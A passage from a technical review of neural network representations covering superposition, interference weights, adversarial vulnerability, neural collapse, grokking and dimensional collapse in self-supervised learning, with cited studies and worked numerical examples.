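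They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. After scaling the output rows to length 1, they found that the average squared dot product between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the dimension of the rows. This is a direct measurement but a weak test of the theory, because random unit vectors in m dimensions have the same average. The result shows that the rows are spread fairly evenly, but not that training arranged them to limit interference or that their overlaps cause errors.

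The evidence about loss is a fit. Liu and colleagues measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

L = C/mᵃ + L₀

with one exponent a for all the models. The constant L₀, which includes the unpredictability of language itself, could vary with the model family and the text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for the Chinchilla models, from a published relation between loss and parameter count.

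The theory predicts that doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 reduces a typical overlap from 0.031 to 0.022 and halves the width-dependent part of the loss. A loss of 3.0, of which 1.0 depends on width, should fall to 2.5. The fitted exponent of 0.91 gives 2.53.

In practice, wider models are usually deeper too. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grew with width m as about m^2.52, so doubling the width meant nearly six times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth also contributes to the loss. They expect well-designed models to keep the two contributions in balance, which would make both fall at a similar rate, but they have no formula for the part due to depth. Interference would produce an exponent near 1, but other causes could too. Shi and colleagues add that the analysis treats tokens as the features and covers only the output layer, so it provides little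 evidence about interference in earlier layers.

A stronger test would be to train language models with the same width, depth and data but different amounts of superposition. Liu and colleagues varied superposition only in their toy model, where more of it gave a lower loss. They suggest encouraging superposition in language models so that smaller ones perform better. They also leave open how loss falls during training, which *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies.

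### Connections that nobody needs

Overlap also affects the connections between features. Suppose a layer stores "French" and "mentions a dog" along overlapping directions, and a later layer reads the French feature to make French words more likely. The later layer's weights point along the French direction, so they also respond slightly to the dog feature. Someone who calculates the strength of every connection between features and outputs will find a link from the dog feature to French words, although it does nothing useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these by-products "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

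Interference can be seen in a toy network by treating it as a simple circuit that copies each feature to its own output. If every feature had its own dimension, each would have a weight of 1 to its own output and 0 to all the others. The actual weights are the dot products between the feature directions, so five features arranged in a pentagon have weights of 0.31 and −0.81 where there should be zeros.

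The main example has 100 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. It has 100 useful connections and 9,900 that an ideal network would set to zero. If all the feature directions have length 1, the overlap bound implies that the root mean square of the unwanted weights is at least 0.2.

Researchers can identify an interference weight by comparing it with the corresponding weight in the ideal network, or by deleting it and measuring the loss, which rises if the weight was useful and stays the same or falls if it wasn't. Olah and colleagues also trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. After longer training, the interference weights formed more regular patterns but still didn't match between networks.

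In an earlier study of a one-layer language model, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) had useful and interference weights of similar size, so researchers could not remove the interference by ignoring small weights. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in a network that had to combine features instead of copying them. The overlap did not persist when they trained the network to convergence.

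Interference is a serious obstacle to reading a whole circuit from a network's weights. With 10 million features in each of two layers, there are 100 trillion possible connections, far too many to delete one at a time. Tracing a single input is easier, because an inactive feature contributes nothing through any of its weights. Olah and colleagues say this was a major reason for developing attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on one input. But such a graph does not describe what the network would do on other inputs. Olah and colleagues also tried less computationally demanding ways to find the useful weights, such as ranking them by average effect, with promising results in toy models.

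Interference weights affect the network's output, so deleting them from the analysis makes it less complete. Olah and colleagues think researchers studying a model's goals can probably ignore these weights, but they are not fully convinced and present the whole note as preliminary. The weights could matter a great deal on unusual inputs that activate many overlapping features at once.

### Counting features in a hidden layer

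For hidden layers, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose estimating how many features a layer uses and comparing this with its number of neurons N. They train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations, add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

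F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

This is the formula for effective rank, applied to latents instead of the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The covariance matrix of a layer with N neurons has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, so its effective rank cannot exceed N, but F can. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to carry the features without interference. They say that a layer with F/N above 1 is using lossy compression, which fits more features into its neurons but with some error.

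A layer with four neurons and eight equally active latents has F = 8 and a ratio of 2. If one latent instead accounts for 93% of the activation and the other seven for 1% each, F falls to 1.48 and the ratio to 0.37. Eight directions in four dimensions must still overlap, so a ratio below 1 doesn't rule out interference between rarely used features.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy networks that each compressed 20 features into five neurons. The estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. In another test, they enlarged the autoencoder's dictionary. The estimated feature count levelled off if the penalty for using many latents was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak, because the autoencoder split single features into several latents.

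They also applied it to small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, and counted about 12 features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the activations into fewer dimensions than that, the networks failed instead of using superposition. This is probably because the tasks use most of the features on every input, so the features are not sparse.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, 21,000 latents were active in one early layer. The paper gives two effective counts for that layer: 5,600 in the text and 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in a figure caption. Both far exceed the number of neurons, but the exact count is uncertain. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the method only to compare networks measured with the same settings.

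### Does interference explain adversarial examples?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. The toy model suggests how overlap could make this possible. Suppose an attacker can change the feature values by a vector of length at most η. If the feature directions have length 1, then before the bias and ReLU the attacker can shift the reading of feature i by at most

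η√(Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²) = η/√Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the feature's capacity, its share of the layer's dimensions. If the feature is at right angles to all the others, the largest shift is η, and the attacker can achieve it only by changing the feature itself, which also changes the correct answer. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, each has a capacity of 1/5, so the largest shift is about 2.2η. Four fifths of that comes from changes to other features.

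Elhage and colleagues found that the toy network's vulnerability to adversarial examples rose with the number of features per dimension, and Shi and colleagues put the increase at more than threefold. Elhage's group hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there were already good explanations that did not involve it. One is that networks rely on patterns that do predict the label but that small changes to the input can alter.

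Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and varied the superposition by changing how often the features were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed antipodal pairs. They also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data, reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a robust one.

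Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately than those of the ordinary version, using the same number of active latents. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some other change could make its activations easier to reconstruct. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, as their theory predicts, but a weaker attack raised it only to 128.

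Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, provide the clearest controlled evidence. They gave a network several numbers as evidence for each class and trained it to choose the class with the largest total. The network first compressed its input into a small number of dimensions with a matrix W, then took the dot product of the result with one direction per class. To make class t beat class s, the most effective small change to the input is proportional to

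Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

where wₜ and wₛ are the two class directions. This changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with that difference, including classes that have nothing to do with the mistake. Attacks found by a standard search closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97.

The researchers always knew the correct class, so they could check that an attack had fooled the network without changing the right answer. When the network had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and vulnerability grew with the number of classes per dimension. In another test, the researchers forced one class direction to stay at right angles to the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs.

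The same mechanism may help explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When the evidence for different classes was independent, separately trained networks arranged their class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data led to similar arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made a truck look like a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. In networks without a narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as stronger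 weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the networks used from 29 to 6.

These correlations explain which scores an attack changes, but not why the network is vulnerable. Any attack that moves the last representation from "truck" towards "car" will also change the scores of classes whose directions overlap with that movement. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' robustness to attack stayed low and roughly constant as the width of the narrow layer changed, so giving the classes enough dimensions did not protect these networks. Earlier layers could still contain interference, which the experiment did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

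If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability to adversarial examples, adversarial training should generally reduce it. Bereska and colleagues tested this with their feature count and found that the result depended on the task and the size of the network.

| Setting | Effect of adversarial training on effective features |
|---|---|
| Two image classes | Increase, up to double |
| Ten image classes | Decrease, by up to 60% |
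| One hidden layer with 8 neurons | Decrease |
| One hidden layer with 512 neurons | Increase, even with ten classes |
| Full-width ResNet-18, early layers | Decrease, by up to half |
| Full-width ResNet-18, late layers | Increase, up to fourfold |

Robustness is therefore linked to fewer features when a network has little capacity for a hard task, but not when it has more capacity than it needs. However, in some three-class tasks, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it, which Bereska and colleagues could not explain.

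Their results count against the idea that more features always make a network more vulnerable. They are weaker evidence against the idea that interference makes it more vulnerable, because F measures how evenly a network uses its latents, not how much their directions overlap. A robust network might add features while reducing the overlaps that an attacker can exploit. Similarly, Gorton and Lewis found that robust toy networks were often less vulnerable than their number of features per dimension would suggest. The arrangement of the features probably matters more than their number, but nobody in this dispute has measured that arrangement throughout the hidden layers of a large network.

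### Few interventions in real networks

To show that interference causes a particular error, an experiment would have to separate two overlapping features, leave everything else unchanged and check whether the error disappears. Few such experiments exist, and the clearest use toy networks. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to control superposition in real models. Bereska and colleagues leave causal experiments to future work and suggest network designs that restrict superposition. None of the studies described here traces a language model's mistake on ordinary text to two overlapping features and corrects it by separating them.

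Researchers can cause interference themselves when they steer a language model. They often steer by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, which also shifts the readings of features with overlapping directions. *Superposition Without Interference* (2026) examines whether reducing these overlaps lets researchers change one feature with less effect on the others. Even if it does, that wouldn't show how many of a model's ordinary errors come from interference.

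## Classifiers trained past zero error lose differences within a class

An image classifier usually ends in a linear layer. Like a linear probe, this layer computes a score w·h + b for each class from its input vector h and picks the class with the highest score. A difference between two cat pictures that leaves the scores unchanged doesn't help the layer classify them. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to such differences when training continues after the classifier gets every training picture right.

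Training can continue after the training error reaches zero because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is still above zero. If the network classifies a picture correctly with a probability of 0.6, the loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and raising the probability to 0.99 cuts the loss to about 0.01. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training.

They trained three standard architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from MNIST's handwritten digits to ImageNet's 1,000 object classes. They tried 10 learning rates per architecture on ImageNet and 25 on each of the other datasets, for a total of 480 training runs. Each run lasted 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the data). For each of the 21 combinations of architecture and dataset, they analysed the run with the lowest final test error. They counted the terminal phase as starting when training accuracy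 reached 99.9%, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because mislabelled pictures can keep a network from ever reaching 100%.

### Four properties and a measure

Neural collapse, as they defined it, consists of four changes in the last layer:

- NC1: the vectors of each class move towards their class mean.
- NC2: the class means, taken relative to the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, and the angles are as wide as possible.
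- NC3: the last layer's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to h.

Their measure of NC1 compares two covariance matrices. Σ_W describes how vectors vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B describes how the class means vary around the overall mean. For C classes the measure is

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

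where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The pseudoinverse Σ_B† works like 1/Σ_B in directions along which the class means differ, and like zero in all others. The measure therefore takes each direction that separates classes, divides the within-class variance there by the between-class variance, and adds up the results. In the earlier example with values 1 and 3 in one class and 7 and 9 in the other, the two variances are 1 and 9, so the measure is (1/9)/2, or about 0.056.

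This measure excludes variation at right angles to all the class means, so a value of zero would not prove that the vectors of a class are identical. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2023) uses the simpler ratio Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B), which includes variation in every direction and equals 0.11 in the example.

Papyan and colleagues saw their measure keep falling well into the terminal phase of training. But Tirer and colleagues point out that in every published experiment it levels off above zero, at a value that depends on the dataset, the architecture and the training settings.

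### Ten classes in nine dimensions

Suppose the means of ten classes all lie at distance 1 from the overall mean, and let m₁ to m₁₀ be the vectors from the overall mean to each of them. These vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. That squared length consists of ten squared lengths and 90 dot products. If every pair has the same angle θ, then

0 = 10 + 90 cos θ, and cos θ = −1/9.

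With ten classes, the angle is about 96.4°. No arrangement can move every pair further apart, because the average cosine has to be −1/9. For C classes the cosine is −1/(C − 1), so the angle is 180° for two classes, 120° for three and just over 90° for a thousand.

Since the ten vectors add up to zero, the other nine determine each one, so they span at most nine dimensions. In this arrangement they spread evenly across all nine. A fully collapsed layer therefore has nine equal nonzero covariance eigenvalues and an effective rank of exactly 9. The rank depends only on the number of labels, so it is the same whether the layer has 64 activations or 4,096, and however varied the pictures are.

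The same geometry appeared in the discussion of superposition. Ten unit directions in nine dimensions must have a total squared overlap of at least 10 × 1/9, or about 1.11. These class means reach that minimum, since each of the 90 ordered pairs has a dot product of −1/9.

Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4 if the last layer is the linear classifier that minimizes squared error or the one that maximizes the margin. If the weight vectors are proportional to the class means, the class with the largest m·(h − overall mean) gets the highest score. When all the means are equally long, that is also the class whose mean is closest to h, which is NC4.

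They attribute better test accuracy and robustness to collapse. Between the start of the terminal phase and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations and fell in the other three. The median change across all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and the largest drop was for DenseNet on ImageNet, from 65.0% to 62.4%. The training schedule also cut the learning rate tenfold at two points in each run, which could account for some of the gains.

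### Why the loss favours collapse

Most explanations use what researchers call the unconstrained features model. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of this work, describes the reasoning. A large enough network can put the vector of each training picture almost anywhere, so the model leaves out the earlier layers and treats each h as a free variable that training adjusts directly. With squared error, the loss is

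L = average over pictures of [½|Wh − y|² + (λ_H/2)|h|²] + (λ_W/2C)|W|²

where the target y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The λ terms play the part of weight decay by penalising long feature vectors and large weights.

If the vectors in a class differ, replacing each of them with the class mean lowers the loss. The average squared error cannot rise, because squared error is a convex function of h, and the average of |h|² falls by exactly the within-class variance, by the law of total variance. A solution with any within-class variance therefore cannot be the best one. The same argument works for cross-entropy, which is also convex in h.

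The best solution for squared error is known exactly. Let c = √(λ_W λ_H), and let the layer have at least as many dimensions as there are classes. Tirer and colleagues cite a 2022 theorem by Tirer and Bruna showing that if c is below 1, all vectors of a class coincide, and the class means are at right angles, each with squared length (1 − c)√(λ_W/λ_H). Each class's weight vector is parallel to its mean. With both penalties at 0.01, the squared length is 0.99 and the correct class gets a score of 0.99. With ten classes, subtracting the overall mean from the class means changes the cosine between each pair from 0 to −1/9. If c is above 1, the penalties outweigh the benefit of classifying anything, and all the vectors and weights shrink to zero.

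This model leaves out the input images, so it predicts the same collapse when the labels are random. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites an experiment with random labels by Zhu and colleagues that supports this prediction. Collapse on the training set is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything general about its classes.

In a real network, all pictures pass through the same weights, so training cannot move one vector without affecting others. Tirer and colleagues added a penalty for moving the last vectors away from those of an earlier layer. They proved that when this penalty is strong, the later layer still has less within-class variability than the earlier one, relative to the distances between classes. This fits experiments, in which collapse grows gradually from layer to layer and stays incomplete.

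By 2025 there were proofs for whole networks, each with restrictions. According to Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Dang and colleagues proved in 2023 that the lowest-loss solutions of deep linear networks collapse, and Wu and Mondelli showed in 2025, for an idealised kind of wide network, that vanishing within-class variance is compatible with zero test error. Jacot and colleagues (2025) analysed gradient descent itself in wide networks with weight decay, assuming layers that narrow towards the output, a smooth activation function and a particular starting point. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the claim about lowest-loss solutions to those two architectures, but gradient descent may not reach such solutions.

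The symmetrical picture also assumes classes of similar size. Han and colleagues describe a finding by Fang and colleagues (2021) that when some classes are much rarer than others, the means of the rare classes can merge. The classifier then loses distinctions between classes it was trained to tell apart.

### Subclasses inside a collapsed class

Yang and colleagues trained networks on overly coarse labels to test how much of the difference within a class survives in practice. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until it converged. By the usual measures, the last layer's representations collapsed to five clusters.

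Within each cluster, however, the two original classes still formed separate groups. To quantify this, Yang and colleagues laid out each cluster's vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points close together, and had a clustering algorithm divide them into two groups. They then trained a linear probe on the original vectors with the resulting ten group labels. It classified CIFAR-10 test pictures into the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The only information about the original classes that went into the procedure was that each merged class contained two of them. (The researchers did use the true labels afterwards, to match each group with a class name.)

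The separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs. The output layer for the five merged labels can't distinguish an airplane from a dog, but a newly trained linear probe can. Although the variance that separates the two is now very small compared with the distances between the five clusters, the probe can compensate with larger weights.

The structure of the pictures shapes the representation early in training, and the labels reshape it later. The vectors first grouped by the ten original classes, even though the network never saw those labels, and later drew together into five clusters. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two, making 20 labels, the vectors again formed ten groups first and then separated by label.

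Subclasses do not always survive, and the main experiment used pairs that favoured their survival. Airplanes and dogs have little in common, so a network probably needs separate features to recognise them as one class. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-100 with its 20 official superclasses, each made up of five related classes. Bicycles were then mixed with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although bicycles and motorcycles stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random, the subclasses were much better separated. Subclass structure survived in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and how much survived varied with the learning rate and weight decay.

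A version of the result has been proved for a network with one hidden layer, a specially chosen activation function and fixed output weights, trained on data in four clusters, two per label. After a set number of training steps, hidden vectors from different clusters with the same label are much further apart than hidden vectors from the same cluster.

### Collapse and transfer to new classes

Engineers often reuse a trained classifier by removing its last layer and training a new one on the frozen vectors for a different task. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that neural collapse explains why this works, even with a handful of examples per new class. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ they define

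V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2|μ₁ − μ₂|²)

where Var is a class's average squared distance from its mean. In the example with values 1, 3, 7 and 9, V is 2/72, or 0.028.

They first show that if V is small on the training pictures, it should also be small on new pictures of the same classes, given enough data. If the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes, V should also be small for them, with a gap that shrinks as the number of training classes grows. When V is small, a few examples are enough to locate each class. If a classifier assigns each picture to the nearest of k class means, estimated from n examples per class, its expected error is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples of each, this is 76.8V, so V must be below about 0.01 for the bound to be better than guessing. They obtain much tighter bounds under stronger assumptions about the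 shape of the classes.

They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze the vectors and fitted a linear classifier to tasks with five new classes. On the Mini-ImageNet benchmark, their best version reached 61% accuracy with one example per class and 75% with five. Training on more classes lowered V on the new classes and improved accuracy, but it also tended to raise V on the training classes, because the task was harder. The networks that transferred best had therefore collapsed less on their training data.

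That pattern is stronger evidence for training on many classes than for collapse. A low V on the new classes means nearly the same thing as those classes being easy to separate, so its link with accuracy is expected. V was also considerably larger on the new classes than on the old ones in all but one of the datasets.

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, found the opposite relation when they kept the training classes fixed and changed the loss. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, then measured the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the frozen vectors for eight other datasets. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

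| Training loss | ImageNet | Pets, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0 | 92.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 92.9 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 92.5 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 91.1 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 84.7 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Every alternative that significantly improved ImageNet accuracy also separated the ImageNet classes more cleanly, apparently by reducing the variation within them. The frozen vectors then worked less well on most other datasets. Telling car models apart became much harder, but performance on pet breeds hardly changed except with squared error. A likely reason is that ImageNet has over a hundred classes of dog breeds but only a few broad classes of car, so training on its labels preserves differences between breeds but not between car models.

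When Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the new task, the differences nearly vanished, with average accuracy over the eight datasets ranging from 85.1% to 86.4%. Comparisons with CKA showed that networks trained with different losses had similar representations except in about the last third of their layers. Much of the detail that is hard to read from the last layer is therefore probably still present in earlier layers, where a new task can use it, although fine-tuning could also have relearned the missing detail from the new labels.

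In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) also report simple experiments in which more collapse went with worse transfer. Their main point is that collapse on training data must be distinguished from collapse on test data. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the vectors collapsed for the training pictures but not for the test pictures. Vectors for new pictures could not, in general, collapse exactly onto the right class mean. If they did, it would have to happen for a training set of any size, so even a network trained on ten pictures would classify new ones as well as any classifier could.

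Galanti and colleagues reported collapse on test pictures, but by a looser standard. They found that V decreases during training, whereas Hui and colleagues require the variance to approach zero as training continues on a fixed dataset. Both observations can hold for the same network. Hui and colleagues also found that a larger training set produced more collapse on test data and less on training data, so measuring only one can be misleading.

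The more recent work that Han and colleagues review has not settled the matter. Munn and colleagues (2024) connect collapse with better learning from a few examples, while Hong and Ling (2024) found that collapse goes with good generalisation only if the signal in the data is strong enough relative to the noise. The transfer results suggest that collapse is harmful when the new task needs distinctions within an old class, but not when it needs only those the old labels already required.

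### Fitting first and compressing later

An older claim about training, made by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby in 2017, went further than neural collapse. They proposed that networks learn in two phases. First, a layer's representation Z gains information about the label Y. Then it loses information about the input X that isn't needed to predict the label. They drew on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to keep what is relevant to Y in as few bits as possible. They used the mutual information between Z and the input, I(Z;X), and between Z and the label, I(Z;Y), where mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

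Saxe and colleagues replied in 2018 that the second phase depended on the activation function. They found it with tanh, which flattens out at both ends, but generally not with ReLU, and they saw no causal link between compression and generalisation. The measurement itself also has a basic problem. In a network without randomness, Z is a fixed function of X, and if both vary continuously, I(Z;X) can be infinite, because a reader can in principle perfectly distinguish even two vectors that are 0.001 apart. Researchers usually add a little noise to Z to get a finite number, but the amount of noise then determines which differences affect the result.

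Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, use this noisy version and connect it to neural collapse. Scale the vectors so that the longest has length 1, and let V now be their average squared distance from the class mean over all possible inputs, not just the training set. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each activation, they prove that

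I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y) ≤ V / (2σ²).

The left side is the information about the input that is unrelated to the label. At σ = 0.1, reducing V from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowers the limit from 0.5 to 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). But at σ = 0.001, the limit for the smaller V is 50 nats, so almost no information need be lost. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues observed. Compression makes detail vulnerable to noise, but the detail may still be recoverable if it is read precisely enough.

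A second bound in the paper concerns grokking, in which a network memorises its training data but does well on new data only much later. Let m be the distance from a class's mean to the boundary with a rival class. The probability that a new example falls on the wrong side is at most 1/(1 + m²/V). At m = 0.3, reducing V from 0.09 to 0.01 lowers this limit from 50% to 10%, even if the classifier doesn't change.

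The delay comes from weight decay. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the training loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the within-class variance after a number proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay. At λ = 0.01, the variance therefore takes roughly a hundred times as many steps as the loss, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem uses squared error and builds on the work of Jacot and colleagues, with the same restrictions on architecture and starting weights.

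They tested the explanation on MNIST with a four-layer network whose initial weights were eight times the usual size, a setting known to produce grokking. Within-class variance on the training set fell at about the time test accuracy rose, long after the network had fitted the training data, and stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier. After 100,000 steps, training accuracy was 100% and test accuracy was 88%. Their estimates of the surplus information also fell, but these are less reliable because the method first compresses the variables into four dimensions, and some estimates were negative, which true mutual information cannot be. A second measure of dependence showed the same trend.

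Han and colleagues observed a different order of events. They trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, the standard task for grokking, and saw the training vectors begin to cluster by class while the network was still only memorising. The sharp change when generalisation began was in flatness, meaning how little the loss is affected by small changes to the last layer's weights. The two groups used different tasks and different measures of clustering, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

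Han and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a penalty that kept it from clustering its classes tightly, and this did not affect its accuracy on new pictures. A penalty against flatness delayed generalisation, even in networks and datasets that do not normally show grokking. They also proved that collapse leads to flatness under the standard assumptions, which would explain why the two so often appear together. These results are consistent with the bound on test error, because a small within-class variance can be enough for good generalisation without being necessary.

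## Self-supervised models that use too few dimensions

A classifier's labels determine which pictures it must keep apart, but self-supervised training uses no labels. A common form creates two altered copies of each picture, called views, by random cropping, recolouring or blurring. The network turns each view into an embedding, the vector used to compute the loss, and training makes the two embeddings more similar. The simplest loss is the average of |z − z′|² over all pictures, where z and z′ are the embeddings of a picture's two views.

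A network can bring this loss to zero by outputting the same vector for every input. This is called complete collapse, and it erases all distinctions between inputs, so nothing that uses the vectors can recover them. In dimensional collapse, which is milder, embeddings still differ but occupy only a small subspace of the available dimensions. Both resemble neural collapse with each picture as its own class. But unlike a classifier's loss, which keeps class means apart, a loss that only rewards agreement between views does nothing to separate different pictures.

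### Predicting the average outcome

Many methods add a predictor, a small network that predicts the embedding of one view from the embedding of the other. These models are called joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) points out that they usually train on squared error, with no term for the overall distribution of the embeddings.

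Let t be the target embedding and g(c) the prediction from a context c. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E|t − g(c)|² = E|t − E[t|c]|² + E|E[t|c] − g(c)|²

Here E[t|c] is the conditional mean, the average of the targets that can follow the context. No predictor can reduce the first part, and the second part is zero when the predictor outputs this mean. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and rolls left (t = −1) or right (t = +1) equally often. The best prediction is 0, which describes neither outcome and has an error of 1.

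The encoder, which produces the embeddings, can still lower the error. If it stops recording which way the ball went, t is always 0 and so is the error. Designers often want the encoder to discard unpredictable low-level detail, and *MM-LeJEPA* (2026) describes the freedom to do so as a property of the method. However, discarding the ball's direction lowers the loss just as discarding camera noise does, and an encoder that outputs a constant makes the target perfectly predictable.

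### Collapsed dimensions in a contrastive model

Contrastive methods prevent complete collapse with negative pairs, which are embeddings of different pictures that the loss pushes apart. For each picture, the loss is

−ln [ exp(−|z − z′|²/2) / Σⱼ exp(−|z − zⱼ|²/2) ]

where the sum covers the matching view and the other pictures in the batch. If the network outputs a constant, all the terms are equal and the loss is the logarithm of their number, about 5.5 for 256 terms. Separating the pictures lowers it.

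A model can separate pictures without using every dimension of its embeddings. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive model, for 100 epochs on ImageNet and computed the covariance spectrum of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation pictures. Some of the values were practically zero, which means the embeddings barely varied in those directions. The researchers traced this loss of dimensions to two causes, which they analysed in linear networks.

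The first is augmentation, the random alteration that produces the views. In a network with a single weight matrix W, training changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ_data − Σ_aug

Σ_data and Σ_aug are covariance matrices, the first of differences between pictures and the second of differences between views of the same picture. Both give more weight to pairs of pictures that the network still places close together. If X stays fixed, the network's weights along each eigenvector of X grow or shrink exponentially, depending on the sign of the eigenvalue.

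Suppose the data have variances of 4 and 1 along two directions, and augmentation adds variances of 0.5 and 2. The eigenvalues of X are then 3.5 and −1. After one unit of time, the weights along the first direction have grown by a factor of e^3.5, or about 33, while those along the second have shrunk to e^−1, or about 0.37. The second direction does distinguish the pictures, but augmentation varies it more than the data do, so the network suppresses it. In a real run X changes as the embeddings spread out, which stops the growth of the first direction. Jing and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with 16 input dimensions, where strong augmentation of eight of them drove singular values of W towards zero. (A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches certain perpendicular directions.)

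The second cause operates even when augmentation is weak, provided the network has more than one layer. With two weight matrices, training first lines up the directions that the first matrix produces with those the second one reads. After that, each pair of matching singular values σ₁ and σ₂ follows

dσ₁/dt = gσ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = gσ₂σ₁²

where g is the strength of X along that direction. Each layer's growth depends on how large the other layer's value already is, so directions that start ahead pull further ahead.

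Suppose two directions both have g = 1, and each layer starts at 0.1 in the first direction and 0.05 in the second. When the first direction reaches 1 in both layers, the second has reached only 0.058. The overall gain, σ₁σ₂, has risen from 0.01 to 1 in the first direction but only from 0.0025 to 0.0033 in the second, so the ratio between the two gains has grown from 4 to about 300. In a single layer with the same g in both directions, the ratio would have stayed at 4.

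Strong augmentation shrinks a direction, whereas stacked layers leave it small without shrinking it, since no singular value in these equations falls while g is positive. In both cases the remaining value is small but nonzero, so a newly trained linear probe could in principle amplify it, though rounding and noise limit how far that works.

### Stop-gradient and the predictor

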